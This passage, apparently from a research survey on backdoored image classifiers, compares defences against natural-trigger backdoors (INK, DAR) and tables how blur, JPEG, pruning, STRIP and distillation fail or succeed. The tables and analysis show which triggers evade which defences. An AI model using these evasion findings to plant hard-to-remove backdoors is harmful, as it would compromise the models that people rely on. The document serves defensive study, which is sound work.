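| | Transformation | Search | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
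| Access to the model | Predictions only | Usually the weights; a few methods need only probabilities | Weights to repair the model; probabilities to train a new student |
| Clean data | Often none; some detectors need a few images | From a few dozen to a few thousand images | About 5% of the training set for repair; usually more for a new student |
| Time | Once per image: almost nothing for a flip, up to several seconds for purifiers | Once per model: from about a minute to several hours | Once per model: a few passes through the trusted images for repair, a full training run for a new student |
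| Clean accuracy lost | Under 1 point for a flip, 2.5–4.3 for shrinking and padding, about 1–7 on average for purifiers | None for detection alone; usually under 5 points after repair | About 1–4 points for repair on CIFAR-10, about 12 on CIFAR-100, nearly everything for NAD on ImageNet |
| Handles well | Patches in a fixed place; purifiers also remove many overlays and warps | Small patches; newer searches also find warps and filters | Patches, overlays, reflections and warps |
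| Misses | Triggers trained to survive transformations; high contrast | Large or faint triggers, and high contrast, with Neural Cleanse | High contrast and common image patterns, when training a new student; BackWeak |

### Natural triggers against standard defences

Researchers have tested INK and DAR against different sets of defences, and much of the next table is empty. "Yes" means a test exists, and a dash means none does.

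| Defence | INK | DAR |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, affine changes, shrinking and padding | Yes | – |
| Blur or another smoothing filter | Yes | Yes |
| JPEG compression | – | Yes |
| STRIP | – | Yes |
| SCALE-UP, TeCo | – | – |
| Purification with a diffusion model | – | – |
| Neural Cleanse | Yes | – |
| UNICORN, BTI-DBF, DISTIL, DeBackdoor | – | – |
| Distillation into a new student | Yes | Yes |
| NAD | – | Named, but no figures |
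| ARGD | – | – |
| Fine-pruning | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, SAU, CLP, OTBR, spectral signatures | – | Yes |

The INK backdoor survived the input transformations, evaded detection by Neural Cleanse and passed to new student models through distillation, as earlier sections describe. The gaps are largest for the newer trigger searches and for purifiers, which also have the best recent results against artificial triggers.

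*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* reports how blur and JPEG compression affect DAR in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. JPEG compression discards more fine detail at lower quality settings. For comparison, the study includes a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that makes a model misclassify most images. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Change to the image | Adversarial perturbation | DAR, spatial | DAR, frequency |
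|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 99.95 | 100 |
| Blur, width 3 | 25.9 | 99.98 | 100 |
| Blur, width 5 | 12.9 | 99.95 | 100 |
| Blur, width 7 | 12.8 | 99.94 | 100 |
| Blur, width 9 | 12.8 | 99.94 | 100 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 34.9 | 99.98 | 100 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 9.3 | 99.99 | 100 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 0.4 | 99.96 | 100 |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 0.2 | 99.35 | 100 |

The frequency version should survive these changes, because blur and compression mostly keep the low frequencies that form its trigger. The spatial version's survival is more surprising, because a wide blur mixes a small corner patch with the pixels around it. But the wider blurs may not have been much stronger, since the adversarial perturbation succeeded almost equally often at widths 5, 7 and 9. The spatial version also survived JPEG compression at quality 10, which is a harsher test.

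The study then tests seven defences. Those that need clean data use 1% of ImageNet's training images. Fine-pruning removes channels that are rarely active on clean images, then fine-tunes the model. CLP removes channels that are unusually sensitive to changes in the input, and OTBR merges the backdoored model with a pruned copy. STRIP and spectral signatures leave the model unchanged and reject suspicious images.

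For the first five defences, each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate. For the last two, it gives the share of clean images rejected, then the attack success rate with rejected images not counted as successes. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | BadNets, ResNet-50 | DAR frequency, ResNet-50 | DAR spatial, ResNet-50 | DAR frequency, ResNet-18 | DAR spatial, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
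| Fine-tuning | 52.5 / 0.7 | 69.1 / 99.8 | 71.4 / 35.2 | 54.7 / 3.0 | 56.3 / 21.6 |
| Fine-pruning | 70.2 / 0.0 | 68.3 / 100 | 65.5 / 43.6 | 63.7 / 97.3 | 63.3 / 50.8 |
| SAU | 64.1 / 99.5 | 68.4 / 100 | 64.3 / 99.8 | 61.3 / 65.7 | 60.4 / 95.5 |
| CLP | 74.2 / 0.0 | 73.9 / 99.9 | 78.4 / 0.0 | 69.6 / 97.0 | 70.1 / 0.0 |
| OTBR | 60.5 / 99.3 | 60.5 / 100 | 64.9 / 100 | 70.0 / 96.4 | 68.3 / 96.2 |
| STRIP | 5.8 / 95.0 | 6.2 / 38.4 | 6.7 / 83.1 | 3.4 / 95.8 | 6.8 / 82.5 |
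| Spectral signatures | 4.8 / 83.3 | 3.7 / 100 | 3.3 / 99.2 | 4.5 / 93.0 | 3.0 / 94.0 |

Some of these failures are weak evidence about natural triggers, because the same defences also failed against other attacks. OTBR left BadNets, Blended, Refool and WaNet with success rates above 90%, and SAU failed to remove BadNets from the ResNet-50. The results for fine-tuning, fine-pruning and CLP are stronger evidence, because all three removed BadNets but barely affected the frequency version of DAR in the same network.

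Fine-tuning removed most of the frequency version from the ResNet-18, but clean accuracy fell from 68.2% to 54.7%. It removed none of it from the ResNet-50, even though the trusted images should have helped. The defender had 1% of ImageNet's training set, about 12,800 images, and the frequency rule covers about 3% of them. So only about 380 of the correctly labelled images carried the trigger, too few to undo a rule the model had learned from far more images with false labels.

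The design of fine-pruning explains part of its result. The method removes channels that are inactive on clean images, which include those that respond only to a yellow square. Channels that respond to a common pattern should survive because some clean images activate them. But the spatial version survived fine-pruning less well than the frequency version, even though its four main channels were more active on clean images. The fine-tuning step is probably the reason, since fine-tuning alone reduced the spatial version to 35.2% in the ResNet-50, slightly lower than fine-pruning did.

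CLP removed the spatial version completely, so a trigger can be removable even when clean images contain it. This result may be optimistic, because the researchers tried several pruning thresholds and reported the best one that kept accuracy acceptable. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success to choose between thresholds. The 78.4% accuracy is also higher than the 76.7% of a ResNet-50 without a backdoor, so the accuracies may not be exactly comparable.

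The paper suggests that the frequency version resists removal for the same reason it persists through distillation, which is that its pattern is concentrated in certain classes. A defence would have to suppress features that help the model recognise those classes. If so, INK may also be hard to remove wherever contrast helps to identify a class.

### Does it help to combine defences?

Different families often fail on different attacks, so combining them can cover more attacks. In Pang and colleagues' tests, at least one of the four defences in the table worked against each attack. For example, Neural Cleanse missed IMC, but STRIP detected 99% of IMC's triggered images. Both missed the added module, but shrinking and enlarging the image reduced that attack's success rate by 90 percentage points.

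Adapting an attack to evade one defence may also make it easier to catch with another. Pang and colleagues adapted IMC to evade STRIP by training the model to give faintly triggered images their true labels. STRIP mixes pairs of images, which makes the trigger fainter, so the model behaved normally on the mixtures. They then inspected this model with ABS, which searches for neurons that strongly favour a single class. ABS found a small pattern for every class, each with a success rate of about 87%.

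This is some evidence for combining defences, but the attacker prepared only for STRIP, so the test doesn't show what would happen if they prepared for both. ABS flagged all ten classes, which suggests that something is wrong with the model but doesn't identify the target label.

Applying one defence after another can create new problems. Pang and colleagues repaired a backdoored model by retraining it on images with the trigger that Neural Cleanse had recovered. Neural Cleanse then found no backdoor, but ABS found small patterns for every class, and these succeeded about 94% of the time. Before the repair, ABS had found such a pattern for only one class. A defender who repairs a model should therefore check it again with a different method.

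Wang and Zhao still have the best result for a combination of defences. They stopped BackWeak by repairing the teacher with NAD before distilling it, though this reduced clean accuracy somewhat.

Combining defences adds to their drawbacks. For example, two detectors that each independently reject 5% of clean images together reject 9.75%. The benefits multiply only if the defences fail for different reasons. If one defence lets through 10% of triggered images and another lets through 10% of those, only 1% succeed. For INK-I on CIFAR-10, shrinking and padding left a success rate of 99.0%, and distillation left 99.5%. Multiplying these gives 98.5%, so using both would barely reduce the success rate.

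Nobody has tested a combination of these defences against INK or DAR. For INK, a promising candidate is to equalise the contrast of the trusted images before distillation. No image given to the teacher would then have a variance above the threshold, so contrast should not cause the teacher to give the target label. The defender would not need to know the threshold. The student would also learn from equalised images, so equalising every incoming picture later should reduce its accuracy less than it would reduce the original model's.

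Equalising the contrast of the trusted images wouldn't stop the spatial version of DAR, because a plain corner stays plain when the contrast changes. It could also fail if the INK teacher responds to something other than variance. A first test would need only an INK teacher and two students, one distilled on the original trusted images and the other on equalised ones.
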